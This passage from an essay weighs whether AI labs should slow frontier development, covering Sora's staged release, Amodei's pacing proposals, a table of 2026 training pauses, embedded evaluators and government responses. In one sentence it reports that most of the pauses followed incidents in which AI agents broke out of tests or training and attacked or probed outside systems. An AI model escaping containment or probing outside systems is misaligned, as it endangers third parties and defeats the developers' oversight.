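| Labels on social platforms | All eight platforms in a test still removed Sora's metadata in October 2025 |

Even this list overstates the preview's influence. The EU had proposed its Act almost three years before the preview, and California was reacting to a cloned voice. The clearest response to Sora itself came from Tyler Perry, who halted his studio expansion within days of the preview, a decision that protected his own money but didn't help anyone else.

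OpenAI's wait could have achieved little, because the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content first applied to new systems about 30 months after the Sora preview. Kling and Dream Machine came out about four months after the preview, so Europeans were exposed to unmarked video for about 26 months. If every company had waited as long as OpenAI did, the exposure would still have lasted about 20 months.

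Staged release kept ordinary users from using Sora during the 2024 American election campaign, but they could already use rival video generators. OpenAI also spent part of the 298 days between Sora's announcement and its public release making it faster, so safety may not have been the main reason for the wait.

Social media platforms missed the most obvious opportunity to adapt. In February 2024, OpenAI said it planned to attach signed metadata to Sora's videos, which gave platforms ten months' notice that they would need to preserve and display it. They could have done this without a new law or a scientific breakthrough.

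OpenAI gave no such notice for Sora 2, which it announced and launched in an app on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation. Film studios predictably objected to the copying of famous characters, and OpenAI retreated within days. Although supporters of quick releases could call this a success because real use exposed a problem, OpenAI could have heard the same complaints before anyone generated a character by publishing its policy a month earlier.

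Sora 2 also showed that safeguards from a staged release may not last. In February 2024, OpenAI said a filter would reject prompts that asked for other people's intellectual property. Nineteen months later, its opt-out policy for Sora 2 allowed such prompts by default.

### From "pause" to "pacing"

A company that delays a release gives society little extra time to adapt if its rivals catch up in four months, so some people want the whole industry to slow down. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading labs carried on.

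Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asks what people would have done with the extra time. He wanted it for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, but he thinks the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

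That is a reasonable answer for an AI laboratory but a poor one for a school, because a pause in training delays the next system while people still have to cope with the ones they already have. Most American school districts still hadn't trained any teachers on AI by that autumn, so they had a lot of work to do, but the letter wouldn't have taken ChatGPT away from their students.

The public got something like a pause in releases. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for almost a year, about twice as long as the pause the letter had asked for. During that time, the EU negotiated rules for general-purpose models and Hollywood's unions won contracts that covered AI, while most school districts did little. This is only a rough test of a pause, because companies kept training models and releasing other products. Institutions could also have planned around an announced pause with an end date, whereas no one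 could have known that GPT-4 would lead for so long.

By 2026, many people inside the labs wanted at least the option of slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the idea as a company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said in a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

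Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

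He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the basic problem in its headline. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each would still gain most by racing while the other slowed down, and lose most by slowing down alone. Each is therefore better off racing whatever its rival does, so both race.

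Anthropic's promises have changed with this problem. It once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A few months later, Anthropic proposed that the leading labs slow down or pause together, according to a summary from Fudan University. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

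Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doubted that the industry needed to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies can hold back a single product without an agreement, but that leaves each of them to judge its own safety while its rivals gain on it. Meta was also behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company trying to catch up has more to lose from a general slowdown than the leaders do.

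### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. Most of the training pauses followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests or training and attacked or probed outside computer systems.

| When | Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
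| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
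| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve future models | 14 days per model |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported the September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), and Reuters reported the change to Astra's release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Tech Trenches gives the dates for Mythos.

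Only the delayed releases directly gave the public more time. The pauses in training gave the companies time to repair their own security and monitoring. Society needs those repairs too, but a two-week pause in training does not help a school adapt.

Amodei announced Anthropic's latest measures on 30 November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the model's six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

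A one-off delay does much less than slower progress. In the earlier example, a law needs 20 months, during which AI improves 32-fold. Delaying all progress across the industry by six weeks would cut that factor to about 25, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven would cut it to 7.2.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow the rate of progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer left him almost speechless. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the sensible thing was to stop. After the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

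Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add 84 days in total. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. The proposed law might just provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, but the voluntary wait would fall far short. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

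### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a postponement of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. The blog accepts that the delay is probably real, because false statements in a share prospectus carry legal risks. But customers would hardly have noticed it, because Anthropic released new models in September and on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

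Embedded evaluators could help with this because they can look at internal systems the public can't see. In October, Anthropic said six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They couldn't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which was reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

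OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but both companies still choose their own evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the labs aren't delivering the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that tests and audits will matter much unless somebody can act on bad results.

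Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. Amodei's motives matter less if somebody else enforces the rules, and he now says that voluntary action isn't enough. The law Amodei proposes would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also base limits on what a model can do, which avoids relying on computing-power thresholds that go out of date. But he hasn't said what the limits should be, and Diario TI reports that he would leave that to a qualified agency.

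### What governments were willing to do

President Trump refused to slow AI down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could make companies more careful, but it doesn't limit how fast they advance AI.

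China's reaction was hostile too. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, Alberto reports. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei's position could easily look to Beijing like a request to stay behind. He wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

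Even so, the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next due by November. Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either to slower progress.

### What would waiting cost?

Delaying medical research would do much more harm than the 298-day wait for Sora, which hurt few people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing all AI progress by a year could lead to a great many deaths.

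This is a good reason to delay particular capabilities where possible. A company can hold back a tool for cloning faces without slowing anyone's search for new drugs. Holding back only the harmful uses of a general-purpose model is harder, because the same system may help both a biologist and a bioterrorist. Staged access partly solves this, because a developer can let hospitals and security teams use the model before everyone else. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also let companies use a new model for safety work and anything else that doesn't advance the next frontier model.

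Society might also learn less from slower releases. Altman's 2023 argument implies that people absorb ten small improvements more easily than one large one, and learn from each. But institutions can't respond to every release. The lead on Epoch's index has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024, so a school district that takes two years to train its teachers would see about 15 new leading models before it finished. Small steps help most when a response to one system still works for the next. For example, a rule that staff must confirm large payments by phone works against any fake voice or video.

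Holding models back can also create the sudden jump that gradual release is supposed to prevent. After Amodei's first essay, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give society more time to adapt if companies told people what they were holding back, as OpenAI did with Sora. If companies kept quiet, AI would seem to have slowed while the labs' systems kept improving, and nobody outside would know what to prepare for.
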